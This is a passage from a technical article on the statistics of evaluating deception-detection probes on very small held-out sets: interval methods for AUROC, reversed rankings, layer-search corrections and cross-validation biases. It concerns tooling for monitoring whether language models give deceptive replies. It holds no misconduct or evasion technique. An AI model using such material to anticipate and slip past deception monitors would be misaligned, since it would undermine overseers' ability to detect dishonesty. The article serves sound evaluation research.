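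In principle, any test can produce a compatible interval if one tests every candidate φ and keeps those the test doesn't reject. For φ = 0.5, the exact test supplies the distribution of U, because identical score distributions make all 252 placements equally likely. But for φ = 0.7, there is no single distribution of U. A pair of narrow score distributions can have the same AUROC as a pair with one narrow and one wide, but quite different sampling variation. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples (2022)* concludes from this that the Mann-Whitney test cannot be inverted into an interval.

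Fay and Malinovsky avoid the problem by adding an assumption, proportional odds. At every threshold, the odds that a positive scores above it must be the same multiple of the odds that a negative does. Equivalently, some order-preserving transformation turns the two classes' scores into logistic distributions that differ only by a shift. We don't need to know the transformation, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. According to the manual for asht, the R package that implements the method, the interval requires this assumption but the p-value doesn't.

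Probe scores can violate the proportional odds assumption, under which the odds that a deceptive reply scores above a threshold are the same multiple of the odds for an honest reply at every threshold. If a probe ranks some kinds of deception above honest replies and other kinds below them, the multiple is greater than 1 at high thresholds and less than 1 at low ones. An interval that assumes proportional odds can then be too narrow.

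### Computing the Fay-Malinovsky interval

The assumption leaves one variance for each φ. By default the software approximates it with a formula that *Vpo function (2023)*, another page of the asht documentation, gives as

V(φ) = φ(1 − φ)/(mn) × [ 1 + (m + n − 2)/2 × ( (1 − φ)/(2 − φ) + φ/(1 + φ) ) ]

multiplied by a factor for ties, which is 1 if there are none. When the classes are the same size, this is the Hanley-McNeil variance, but evaluated at each candidate φ instead of at A. At φ = 0.5 and five against five it equals 0.0367, exactly the variance that the Mann-Whitney test uses. This is why the interval and the test agree.

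The ends of the interval are the two solutions of

|A − φ| − 1/(2mn) = 1.96 × √V(φ)

The term 1/(2mn) is the continuity correction, which is half a pair, or 0.02 here. You can find the solutions in a spreadsheet by trying values of φ in small steps. For the ten examples they are 0.03 and 0.55. Without the correction, the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.53.

The asht package also has an exact version, which goes through every placement and is practical for fewer than ten examples per class. Fay and Malinovsky say only that their exact intervals appear to be compatible with the exact test. A rough check on the approximation is to replace proportional odds with exponential scores, for which the probability of each ranking is easy to calculate. Under that assumption, U ≤ 4 has probability 2.5% when φ = 0.56 and U ≥ 4 has probability 2.5% when φ = 0.01, so an exact interval would run from 0.01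 to 0.56, slightly wider than the approximate one.

### The ten examples under each method

If scores were unrelated to labels, all 252 rankings would be equally likely. The last column of this table gives the number of rankings for which each interval excludes 0.5. For a 95% interval, this should be at most 12.

| Interval | Ten examples | Contains 0.5 | All positives on top | Rankings that exclude 0.5 |
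|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong | −0.11 to 0.43 | no | 1 to 1 | 24 |
| Hanley-McNeil | −0.10 to 0.42 | no | 1 to 1 | 38 |
| DeLong, logit scale | 0.02 to 0.59 | yes | undefined | 2 |
| Birnbaum-Klose | 0.02 to 0.59 | yes | 0.57 to 1 | 4 |
| C-squared | 0.04 to 0.49 | no | 0.57 to 1 | 20 |
| Studentized permutation | −0.25 to 0.57 | yes | undefined | 8 |
| Fay-Malinovsky, corrected | 0.03 to 0.55 | yes | 0.62 to 1 | 8 |

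Three of the seven intervals exclude 0.5, so the choice of formula determines whether a researcher could claim, from the same ten scores, that the direction ranks examples in reverse.

The methods disagree mostly because they use different standard errors to test the value 0.5. DeLong and Hanley-McNeil, like the bootstrap, estimate the standard error at the observed AUROC of 0.16, which puts 0.5 about 2.5 standard errors away. Birnbaum-Klose and Fay-Malinovsky use the standard error that would apply if the true AUROC were 0.5, which makes the distance 1.5 standard errors for Birnbaum-Klose and 1.8 for Fay-Malinovsky, or 1.7 with the continuity correction. C-squared also adjusts the standard error to the candidate value, but its estimate of q is low for this ranking, so the distance is 2.00, just over the limit of 1.96.

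DeLong's interval wrongly excludes 0.5 in 9.5% of rankings, the same ones in which the percentile bootstrap does. The Hanley-McNeil interval does so in 15%, even though its formula is meant to be conservative, and the C-squared interval in 7.9%. The corrected Fay-Malinovsky interval excludes 0.5 in the same eight rankings for which the exact test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

### Complete separation

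When every positive outscores every negative, the AUROC (A) is 1 and DeLong's standard error is zero, as in the Brunner-Munzel test, so the DeLong interval runs from 1 to 1. The Hanley-McNeil variance is also zero because it contains the factor 1 − A. The logit interval is undefined because the logit of 1 is infinite.

The Birnbaum-Klose interval still works. For A = 1, its lower end simplifies to

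min(m, n) / (min(m, n) + 3.84)

With five positives and five negatives, if every positive scores above every negative, the lower limit is 5/8.84 = 0.57 and the interval runs from 0.57 to 1. If every positive scores below every negative, the interval runs from 0 to 0.43. Ten perfectly ordered examples are therefore consistent with a fairly weak probe, even though the exact p-value is 0.008.

When the observed AUROC is 1, the lower end of the Birnbaum-Klose interval depends only on the size of the smaller class. If positives are the smaller class, the lower end is 0.51 with four positives, 0.44 with three and 0.34 with two. This is useful when a developer has two real incidents and many ordinary transcripts, because two widely scattered positives can both score above all the negatives a quarter of the time by chance. The interval of 0.34 to 1 allows for such a chance result.

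C-squared has no estimate of q under complete separation, so Schüürhuis and colleagues switch to the Birnbaum-Klose interval. If scores are exponentially distributed, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.9 will completely separate five positives from five negatives about a third of the time. They consider complete separation of limited practical relevance, which may be true in clinical trials but not for probes tested on sets this small. The switch also lowers the bottom of the interval when the probe does better. With five positives and five negatives, the C-squared interval is 0.80 to 0.99 if one pair is misordered, but the lower limit drops to 0.57 if none is.

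The Fay-Malinovsky interval has no such jump. The corrected interval starts at 0.57 with one misordered pair and at 0.62 with none. Its lower end is higher than that of the Birnbaum-Klose interval because the proportional odds assumption rules out the split classes that produce the worst-case variance.

### Coverage in larger samples

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated medical tests with normally distributed scores and total samples of 40, 100 and 200 people, mostly divided equally between patients and controls. With 40 people and a true AUROC of 0.9, three standard intervals contained the true value too rarely. Coverage was 88% for an interval based on Bamber's variance estimate, 89% for the ordinary Mann-Whitney interval, and 90% for an interval that assumes normal scores. The last figure is surprising because the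 simulated scores met that assumption.

The Mann-Whitney interval in that study is probably the same as the DeLong interval. Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, prove that DeLong's interval and the Mann-Whitney interval due to Sen are identical. If so, when the probe is good, the DeLong interval's coverage is about six percentage points too low even with 20 examples per class.

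The logit interval did much better, with coverage of up to 96% in the smaller samples. It was undefined in 14 of 10,000 simulated datasets at the smallest size and highest AUROC, all because of complete separation, which happens far more often with five per class. Its median coverage fell to 89% when the patients' scores varied less than the controls', and coverage also fell when they varied more.

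Kottas and colleagues recommend their own formula for small balanced studies of about 50 people:

A ± [ 1.96 × √( A(1 − A)/(0.75N − 1) ) + 1/(2N) ]

where N is the total number of examples. It needs only A and N, and its coverage at N = 40 was close to that of the logit interval. But it should not be stretched to ten examples. Under complete separation the square root is zero and only the correction of 1/20 remains, so the interval would run from 0.95 to 1. For the ten-example ranking it gives −0.17 to 0.49, which again excludes 0.5. It also works badly with unbalanced classes, with a median coverage below 80% at one patient to nine controls.

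Schüürhuis and colleagues compared the coverage of three intervals with 15 to 30 examples per class. When the two classes had equal spreads, coverage of the Brunner-Munzel and studentized permutation intervals fell below 92.5% once the true AUROC exceeded about 0.8. Coverage of the C-squared interval stayed above that level up to an AUROC of about 0.85 with equal class sizes, and up to 0.9 with 30 examples in one class and 15 in the other. All three intervals became too narrow for very good probes.

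Both studies start well above five examples per class, so neither shows what coverage to expect at that size. The counts over the 252 rankings are exact, but they apply only when a direction's scores are unrelated to the labels.

### What to report

For about five examples of each class, the corrected Fay-Malinovsky interval is the best main choice. It stays between 0 and 1, handles complete separation, and agrees with the exact test when there are five examples per class. If no scores are tied, readers can compute it for someone else's paper from the AUROC and class sizes alone. Its weakness is that it assumes proportional odds, and ten examples are too few to check that. The exact version from asht is a good alternative, provided the plan specifies it.

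The Birnbaum-Klose interval is safer when one class has fewer than four examples, or when the analyst expects widely scattered scores, for instance because the positives come from several kinds of deception. But it makes a real signal harder to detect. If scores are exponential and the true AUROC is 0.9, it excludes 0.5 in 46% of held-out sets with five examples per class, compared with 59% for the corrected Fay-Malinovsky interval. An analyst who is unsure can name one as the main interval in the plan and report the other as a check.

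DeLong and Hanley-McNeil intervals are unsuitable at this size. C-squared is a reasonable choice with about 15 or more examples per class. With about 20 or more, DeLong on the logit scale is also reasonable if the two classes have similar spreads. A paper should name the interval method it uses, since "95% CI" could refer to any row of the table.

For the ten examples, a paper could write:

> On ten held-out prompts (five deceptive, five honest), the probe ranked 4 of 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.16. The 95% Fay-Malinovsky interval, with continuity correction and assuming proportional odds, is 0.03 to 0.55. The two-sided exact Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.095.

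## Telling an AUROC below 0.5 from an unlucky draw

An AUROC of 0.16 on ten held-out examples could mean that the probe direction ranks new examples in reverse, is useless, or is good but had an unlucky draw. The exact p-value of 0.095 measures only how surprising the result would be if the direction were useless. To compare the three explanations, a researcher also needs to know how likely this result would be under the other two.

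### The ranking under three explanations

A useless direction makes all 252 label placements equally likely. For a good or reversed direction, the probability of a ranking depends on the score distributions, so the calculation needs a model. Lehmann (1953), in *The Power of Rank Tests*, defined simple families of distributions for this purpose. The best known is

1 − G(x) = (1 − F(x))^(1/η)

where 1 − F(x) is the share of negatives that score above x and 1 − G(x) is the share of positives that do. *Sidak-type tests for the two-sample problem based on precedence and exceedance statistics* (2016) uses this form and notes that η = 1 makes the two distributions identical. Statisticians also call it the proportional hazards model, and *Erich Leo Lehmann* (2012), a survey of Lehmann's work, mentions its connections to Cox's regression for survival times and to ROC curves. The ROC connection is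 easy to see. A threshold that flags a share t of the negatives flags t^(1/η) of the positives, and the area under that curve is η/(1 + η). So η is 1/3 for a true AUROC of 0.25, 1 for 0.5 and 3 for 0.75.

The exponential scores in earlier sections belong to this family, with η as the ratio of the two means. Any other member gives the same ranking probabilities, because an order-preserving transformation turns its scores into exponential ones. We can therefore multiply probabilities from the lowest score upwards, as for complete separation. With j positives and k negatives left, the next score belongs to a positive with probability

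j / (j + kη)

and otherwise to a negative. For P P P N P N N P N N, the steps are:

| Next example | Positives and negatives left | True AUROC 0.25 | True AUROC 0.5 | True AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 and 5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| P | 4 and 5 | 0.706 | 0.444 | 0.211 |
| P | 3 and 5 | 0.643 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| N | 2 and 5 | 0.455 | 0.714 | 0.882 |
| P | 2 and 4 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
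| N | 1 and 4 | 0.571 | 0.800 | 0.923 |
| N | 1 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| P | 1 and 2 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| N, N | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | | 0.0159 | 0.0040 | 0.00013 |

The product for 0.5 is 1/252, as it should be. A useless direction is therefore about 30 times as likely as a good one to produce this ranking. A reversed direction is only 4 times as likely as a useless one to produce it. The ten examples are strong evidence that the direction doesn't work as intended, but only weak evidence that it works backwards.

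Assuming a different AUROC for the reversed direction barely raises the likelihood ratio. Within this family, the ranking is most likely if the true AUROC is 0.23, and even then it is only 4.1 times as likely as under a useless direction. The choice of family matters a little more. In the mirror-image model, where G(x) = F(x)^η, the ratios are 34 to 1 against a good direction and 5.7 to 1 for a reversed one.

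A researcher's conclusion should also depend on how plausible each explanation was beforehand. Suppose a researcher initially gave the direction a 50% chance of being good, 45% of being useless and 5% of being reversed, and assumed the table's AUROC for each case. After this ranking, Bayes' rule changes those probabilities to 2%, 67% and 30%. A researcher who already had a specific reason to expect a reversal would end up more confident in it.

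### Flipping the sign afterwards

The one-sided p-value of 0.048 is valid only if you chose the side before seeing the result. If you choose it afterwards, you would have chosen the other side for an AUROC of 0.84, so the false-positive rate is 9.5%, the same as for the percentile bootstrap interval.

Reporting the AUROC of −θ as 0.84 has the same problem. The original hypothesis, that positives score higher along θ, failed. The hypothesis that they score lower came from the 21 misordered pairs in these ten examples, so those pairs can't also confirm it. Because the ten examples were used to choose the sign, they are no longer held out for the flipped direction.

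*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) tested a rule that a higher score indicates one way an AI agent might have obtained information, and got AUROCs below 0.5 in one of its tests. The paper concludes that the prespecified rule does not transfer and describes the reversed ordering. It rightly declines to present the reversed score as a new detector, because that would answer a different question. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) reports a smaller reversal. Its model of how tokens on a cryptocurrency platform were classified had an AUROC of 0.464 on later data, so the negated score had one of 0.536. The paper uses 0.536 only to check its arithmetic, and it requires a new preregistration and a new held-out cohort for any revised model.

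Some methods find a direction without labels and without determining its sign, but the sign should still come from training data. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, finds the main direction along which activations differ within pairs of true and false sentences. Swapping "true" and "false" within any pair leaves that line unchanged, so the method needs labels only to decide which end means "true", and Vicidomini decides this on the training folds.

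### Searching through layers

An AUROC of 0.16 is also less surprising if it is the most extreme value from many layers. Suppose a model has 30 layers and their directions give independent, useless rankings of the ten examples. Each has a 12/252 chance of an AUROC of 0.16 or lower, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 12/252)³⁰ = 0.77

There is a 95% chance that at least one layer has an AUROC of 0.16 or lower, or 0.84 or higher, and a 21% chance that at least one layer separates the classes completely.

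Real layers are not independent, because each one adds its output to the same residual stream, but choosing the best layer still inflates the AUROC. Vicidomini took the highest AUROC over 29 layers on 45 sentence pairs, then repeated the whole procedure 200 times, randomly swapping the true and false labels within pairs each time. The highest AUROC averaged 0.588 with random labels, and 5% of runs exceeded 0.664. With the real labels, the highest AUROC was 0.938, so the search over layers can't explain that result.

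The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It is valid for any kind of dependence between layers, but with 30 layers, a test on five examples of each class cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.24. Complete separation at one layer remains significant only with at least seven examples of each class. With seven, the corrected p-value is 0.017.

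Simulated comparisons can also limit how small a p-value can be. Yen compared a probe with 100 probes trained on shuffled labels, so no p-value could be much below 0.01. None could have been significant after correction for 21 layers, and Yen describes the comparison as uninformative. With 2,000 random directions, the minimum was much lower, but one layer's p-value still rose from 0.046 to 0.93 after correction.

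### A permutation test for the most extreme layer

A permutation test can correct for the search without assuming that layers are independent. If the directions came from separate training data, the researcher can do the following:

1. Compute the held-out AUROC at every layer and record its largest distance from 0.5.
2. Assign the five positive labels to a different set of examples, using the same assignment at every layer. Recompute all the AUROCs and record the largest distance again.
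3. Repeat this for all 252 assignments. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the original one, whose largest distance is at least the observed one.

Using the same label assignment at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. Suppose layer 20 again gives the ranking P P P N P N N P N N, with an AUROC of 0.16. Layer 21 ranks the examples in the same order except that the fifth and sixth are swapped, which raises the AUROC to 0.20. The largest distance from 0.5 is 0.34, at layer 20.

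At each layer, 24 of the 252 assignments give a distance of at least 0.34, and 20 of these assignments are the same at both layers. So 28 different assignments reach 0.34 at one or both layers, and the p-value is 28/252 = 0.111. Bonferroni gives 48/252 = 0.19 because it counts the 20 shared assignments twice. With 30 highly correlated layers, it counts many of the shared assignments up to 30 times, which makes it too strict.

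By the same reasoning, the p-value for complete separation at one of 30 layers depends on how similarly the layers divide the examples. If every layer puts the same five examples at the bottom, the p-value is 2/252 = 0.008, the same as for a single layer. If every layer divides the examples differently, it can be as high as 60/252 = 0.24.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare the layers of two models, and traces it to Westfall and Young's 1993 "maxT" procedure. It applies the same permutation to all layers, and warns that p-values are too small if they don't account for the selection. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) also selects the maximum again after each permutation, over all the combinations it specified in advance.

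If the directions were fitted on separate data, each permutation only has to repeat the search over layers. If the AUROCs come from cross-validation, the researcher also has to refit the directions each time. Miglani and colleagues repeated the layer selection in one analysis but chose the best layer before permuting in another, and they acknowledge that the second analysis doesn't account for selection. For matched pairs, the researcher has to swap labels within pairs, as Vicidomini did. With five pairs, there are only 32 combinations of swaps, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625.

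With larger sets, analysts usually draw label assignments at random. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of random assignments and b is the number that match or exceed the observed value. The 1 in the numerator prevents a p-value of zero.

A reversal that appears in several neighbouring layers can still be due to chance, because results from neighbouring layers are often correlated. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, a search for the first layer at which a protein model's activations reveal where a molecule would bind. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers, they added a weak signal from layer 20 onwards. A rule that required three consecutive layers above a threshold placed the start of the signal at layer 1. The same rule gave false alarms on 12 to 17% of permuted real data,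 compared with 4 to 7% for a rule that required five. The right number of layers depends on the correlation, so five isn't a general solution. The permutation test on the largest deviation doesn't require choosing a number.

Passing this test shows that the scores are related to the labels at some layer, but not that training the direction produced that relation. Yen's probe had AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.18 at two layers, significantly below chance, but both values lay within the range covered by 95% of random directions.

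### Testing a reversal on a fresh draw

New examples can test a reversal without the problem of having suggested it. The procedure for a second set of ten is:

1. Fix the layer, the direction and every other setting. Write down that positives should score lower this time.
2. Collect five new prompts of each class in the same way as before. Paraphrases of the old prompts don't count.
3. Score them once and compute the one-sided exact p-value for a low AUROC.
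4. Report both draws, whatever the second one shows.

If the fresh draw also has an AUROC of 0.16, its one-sided p-value is 12/252 = 0.048. The researcher can use this p-value, unlike the one from the first draw, because the hypothesis was formed on separate data.

A researcher can combine the draws by adding their U values, but only if they planned both from the start. If U = 4 in each draw, 8 of the 50 pairs are correct. For a useless direction there are 252 × 252 = 63,504 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 386 of them total 8 or less. The two-sided p-value is 772/63,504 = 0.012. This method compares examples only within a draw, so it still works if all the scores in the second draw are higher, for instance because the new prompts are longer.

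With two planned draws, the combined result is significant at the 5% level if at most 11 or at least 39 of the 50 pairs are correct, meaning an average AUROC of at most 0.22 or at least 0.78. With a single draw, the AUROC must be at most 0.08 or at least 0.92.

If a researcher decides to collect and pool a second draw after seeing an AUROC of 0.16, the low first result makes a low total much more likely. The total U will be at most 11 if the second U is 7 or less, which happens for a useless direction in 39 of 252 placements, or 15% of the time. If the researcher instead tests the first draw at the 5% level, and collects and pools a second draw only when the first isn't significant, the overall false-positive rate is 6.5%.

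The plan can allow an early stop while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 5%. For example, the researcher can stop after the first draw if it is completely separated, and otherwise collect the second draw and apply the limits of 11 and 39 to the total. This design has a false-positive rate of 4.9%.

*Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* (Nowak, Mütze and Konietschke, 2022) develops general plans of this kind for clinical trials, dividing the permitted error rate among the planned looks at the data (error spending). Its calculations rely on large-sample approximations, and the smallest trial it simulates has 144 patients. For two sets of ten, counting the combinations directly is easy and exact.

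A plan should require more than agreement in direction, because a useless feature would match the sign of the first result about half the time. *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* (2026) planned a primary set of 1,136 cases and a replication set of 1,063. A new feature had to raise the AUROC by at least 0.05 in the primary set, with a 99% interval above zero, and the change had to have the same sign in the replication. The AUROC rose by 0.0009 in the primary set and 0.0002 in the replication, so the feature met the replication condition but failed overall.

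The researcher can also combine the draws using a likelihood ratio. If the fresh draw had the same ranking as the first, the two results together would be about 16 times as likely under a true AUROC of 0.25 as under 0.5. This ratio doesn't depend on the stopping rule, but the researcher has to report every draw and choose both AUROCs and the model in advance.

### Why another split is not a fresh draw

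Splitting the existing examples differently and refitting the direction is much easier than collecting new examples, but it reuses the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be unusual, every split is affected, and the results of different splits are strongly related. Trying new splits until the AUROC rises above 0.5 also just selects a favourable result.

Averaging over many splits removes some of the arbitrariness of a single split. Varoquaux found that 50 random splits gave slightly smaller errors than leaving out one example at a time, but the errors remained large. With about 100 brain-imaging observations, the cross-validated accuracy was typically within 10 percentage points of the accuracy on a large independent set. The standard error across folds was too small because the folds share data, and it gave error bounds that were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

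The exact test for a fixed direction doesn't apply to cross-validated AUROCs either. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that, when labels carry no information, the AUROC from pooled cross-validation scores varies more than the Mann-Whitney formula predicts. It multiplies the formula's standard deviation by 1.4 to cover the largest increase it measured. If the same factor applied with five examples in each class, the standard deviation would be 0.27 instead of 0.19, and an AUROC of 0.16 would be only 1.3 standard deviations below 0.5. The factor comes from larger datasets, so it could be different for ten examples. Neuroskeptic, in *Machine Learning*, describes an experiment by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers trained on small samples of pure noise regularly exceeded 50% accuracy, whatever the type of cross-validation.

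Re-splitting can still show how much a result depends on one split. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions in training. The test used one planned contrast across all layers, which avoided a search for the best layer, and subtracted a baseline estimated from the data. One result had p = 0.0075, but when Braun recalculated the baseline with other random splits, the baseline varied more than the permutation test had allowed for, and the p-value rose to 0.0745.

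A cross-validated AUROC can greatly overstate how well a probe will do on new data. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), a probe for whether a model's cooking answers were correct had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.683 on 100 prompts. Its AUROC on 193 newly generated prompts was 0.509. The paper describes the new prompts as coming from the same distribution and attributes the drop to cross-validation. But the share of correct answers also fell from 58% to 28.5%, which suggests that the new prompts were harder or the grading stricter. Some of the drop in AUROC may therefore reflect a change in the data. A fresh draw is easiest to interpret if its prompts and labels come from the same process as the originals.

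Other studies have found little optimistic bias. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used nested cross-validation and estimated it at 0.010 or less. Nested cross-validation can measure the effect of selection but not performance on prompts collected later.

### How many examples a fresh draw needs

A test on ten new examples will often miss a real reversal. If the true AUROC is 0.25 and the scores follow the Lehmann model, the observed AUROC will be 0.16 or lower in only 37% of draws with five examples of each class. A second AUROC of 0.3 would therefore not refute the reversal, even though its p-value would be well above 0.05.

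The Hanley-McNeil formula also gives the standard error (SE) to expect in a future draw, if A is an assumed true AUROC instead of the observed one. With n examples of each class and A = 0.75, it becomes

SE = √( 0.1875 × [ 1 + 0.629(n − 1) ] ) / n

which is 0.16 at five against five and 0.08 at 20 against 20. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many examples. The values are the same for a reversed AUROC of 0.25.

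For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the effect 80% of the time, the distance between A and 0.5 has to be at least

1.96 × √((2n + 1)/(12n²)) + 0.84 × SE

The square root is the standard deviation of the AUROC for a useless direction. With n = 20, the sum is 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25, so 20 examples of each class are enough to detect a true AUROC of 0.75 or 0.25. If the researcher committed in advance to testing only for a reversal, 1.645 replaces 1.96, and 16 of each class are enough. Estimating a true AUROC of 0.75 to within about 0.1 takes roughly 46 of each class.

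Adding only negatives reduces the standard error up to a point. With three positives and unlimited negatives, the standard error for a true AUROC of 0.75 is 0.16, the same as with five of each. It will be larger if the positives' scores are more scattered than in the model.

Even a few hundred examples may not be enough to identify a weak reversal. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* also trained probes for five qualities of the model's answers and tested them on the 193 prompts. Three of the AUROCs were below 0.5, at 0.439, 0.442 and 0.480. The paper attributes these values to the probes detecting features inversely related to the labels. But with the class sizes in this test, the AUROC of a useless direction has a standard deviation between 0.04 and 0.05. None of the three values is more than 1.3 standard deviations below 0.5, so chance could explain each of them.

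### Significant results with the wrong sign

A small test can miss a real effect, and when it does find a significant result, that result may point in the wrong direction and will usually exaggerate the effect. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called these type S (sign) and type M (magnitude) errors in a 2014 paper, and recommended that researchers estimate both for a plausible true effect, in addition to the usual power calculation.

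Both are easy to work out for five examples of each class, where two-sided significance requires U ≤ 2 or U ≥ 23. Adding up the probabilities of those eight rankings under the Lehmann model gives:

| True AUROC | Chance of a significant result at 5 v 5 | Share of significant results with the wrong sign | Examples per class for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.7% | 23% | about 520 |
| 0.60 | 5.2% | 8% | 130 |
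| 0.75 | 19% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 0.90 | 59% | below 0.1% | about 7 |

The last column uses the normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest sample.

With five examples per class, a significant reversal is mainly a risk for weak probes and is almost impossible for a good one. If a lab tests 200 probes with a true AUROC of 0.6 on ten examples each, it should expect about ten significant results, including about one where the probe appears reversed. If the lab reports only that one, readers can't tell that it happened by chance.

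The exaggeration is large even when the sign is right. An AUROC above 0.5 must be at least 0.92 to be significant. If the true value is 0.6, a significant result above 0.5 is therefore at least 0.42 from chance, more than four times the true distance of 0.10. A fresh draw will probably give a much lower AUROC, even if nothing about the model or the prompts has changed.

Selective publication can spread this exaggeration through a literature. Varoquaux combined several reviews of brain-imaging studies and found that smaller studies generally reported higher prediction accuracy. Journals' preference for significant results could explain the pattern, because a small study needs high accuracy to get a significant result. But he notes that larger studies also tend to include more varied people and scans, which would make prediction harder.

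## What makes a probe rank in reverse

Once a fresh draw has confirmed a reversed ranking, chance is no longer a convincing explanation, and the researcher has to find the cause. Sometimes it is the procedure. Cross-validation can push the AUROC well below 0.5 on random data, and accidentally swapping the labels turns an AUROC of 0.84 into 0.16. In other cases, the probe has learned a feature that correlates positively with the property in the training examples and negatively in the test examples. Flipping the probe's sign permanently fixes swapped labels, but it doesn't fix a cross-validation problem. If the reversal comes from a change in the data, flipping the sign works only until the data change again.

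### How held-out examples shift the training means

Suppose a researcher has only four positives and four negatives in total, and each activation has a single coordinate:

- positives: 1, 4, 6, 9
- negatives: 2, 3, 7, 8

Both classes average 5, and the positive is higher in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the coordinate is useless for ranking. If we hold out the positives 6 and 9 and the negatives 2 and 3, the held-out positives average 7.5 and the held-out negatives 2.5. Since each class averages 5 overall, its training mean must be on the opposite side of 5 from its held-out mean. The training positives, 1 and 4, average 2.5, and the training negatives, 7 and 8, average 7.5, so the difference of class means is θ = 2.5 − 7.5 = −5. The held-out positives score −30 and −45, and the held-out negatives score −10 and −15. Both positives score below both negatives, so the AUROC is 0.

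The same thing happens with any number of coordinates. Let D be the difference between the class means in the whole pool, with N examples of each class, and let d be the difference between the class means of the held-out part, with k of each. The class totals have to add up, so the training part gives

θ = (N·D − k·d) / (N − k)

The mean score of the held-out positives minus that of the held-out negatives is θ·d. If D is zero, this difference equals −k‖d‖²/(N − k), which is never positive. In the example, there are 36 ways to hold out two from each class. The AUROC is never above 0.5 in any of them, and it averages 0.31.

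Leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out one positive and one negative at a time, fits the direction on the rest, and counts how often the positive scores higher. With these eight numbers, the negative scores higher in all 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.

*Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) traced below-chance accuracy in brain-imaging research to this dependence between training and test means. A blog post about the paper illustrates it with 12 examples of each class, drawn from normal distributions whose means were only 0.2 apart. In one of three folds, the test means fell on the wrong sides, and the classifier got one of eight held-out examples right.

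More folds don't help, because every fold draws on the same pool. But the effect averages out over many datasets. Across all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight numbers as positive, the mean leave-pair-out AUROC is exactly 0.5, because for any given training set, either of the two held-out numbers is equally likely to be the positive one. The distribution is still lopsided. The eight labellings that give the classes equal means all have an AUROC of 0, while only two labellings have an AUROC of 1. Jamalabadi and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in accuracy, with the most common value above chance and a tail far below it.

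The ordinary exact test therefore doesn't apply. With four examples of each class, an AUROC of 0 has a one-sided p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, for a fixed direction, but 8/70, or 0.11, under leave-pair-out. With five examples of each class, refitting the direction after every relabelling requires 252 × 25 = 6,300 fits, which takes seconds for a difference of means. A single split into training and test examples doesn't have this problem, because an opposite shift of the two means is then a chance event that the exact test already allows for.

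A reader of the blog post described a classifier that used neural recordings to identify which of two sounds was played. Its accuracy was about 30%, while shuffled labels gave the expected 50%. The post's author replied that the cause was probably a labelling or processing error. Those errors are the right thing to check first, but nearly equal class means would produce the same pattern, because most shuffled labellings don't have such closely matched means.

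### Scores pooled across folds

Another cross-validation problem, which lowers the AUROC even on average, arises when the researcher pools scores from different folds and computes a single AUROC.

The simplest case is leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out each example in turn. Suppose there are five positives and five negatives, and a logistic probe that has learned nothing outputs the share of positives in its training data. Holding out a positive leaves four positives among the nine training examples, so the probe outputs 0.44. Holding out a negative leaves five, so it outputs 0.56. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the pooled AUROC is 0.

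The constant b in logistic regression causes the reversed ranking. It doesn't change the ranking when one probe scores every example, but here each fold has its own b, and b is lower when the held-out example is positive. Ranking by w·x alone removes this shift. The weights still differ between folds, so the scores are not quite on the same scale.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, analysed the problem for gene-expression data. In simulations with ten-fold cross-validation, pooled AUROCs on random data could fall below 0.3. Stratifying the folds removed most of the bias, but not all. For example, 30 examples split into ten folds gives three per fold, so two equally common classes can't be balanced within a fold. The bias also appeared when they shuffled the labels of a real breast-cancer dataset, and for one type of classifier it exceeded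 the standard error of the AUROC. They warn that researchers could mistake a low AUROC caused by this bias for a genuine signal.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem measured the effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), using random datasets of at least 250 examples with 20 features. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions stray further from the average label, had 0.48. With a strong penalty on large weights, logistic regression had an AUROC of exactly 0. To show that the training labels reveal the test label, they also scored each example by the negative of the average training label, without using its features, and got an AUROC of 1.

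A probe fitted to a few examples with thousands of coordinates needs a strong penalty, and leave-one-out lowers the measured AUROC most when the penalty is strong. When Austin and colleagues reanalysed data on side effects of cancer immunotherapy, leave-one-out gave an AUROC of 0 at several strong penalties, while a corrected version gave 0.845 for the same method. Someone who chose the penalty by ordinary leave-one-out would have picked a much weaker one.

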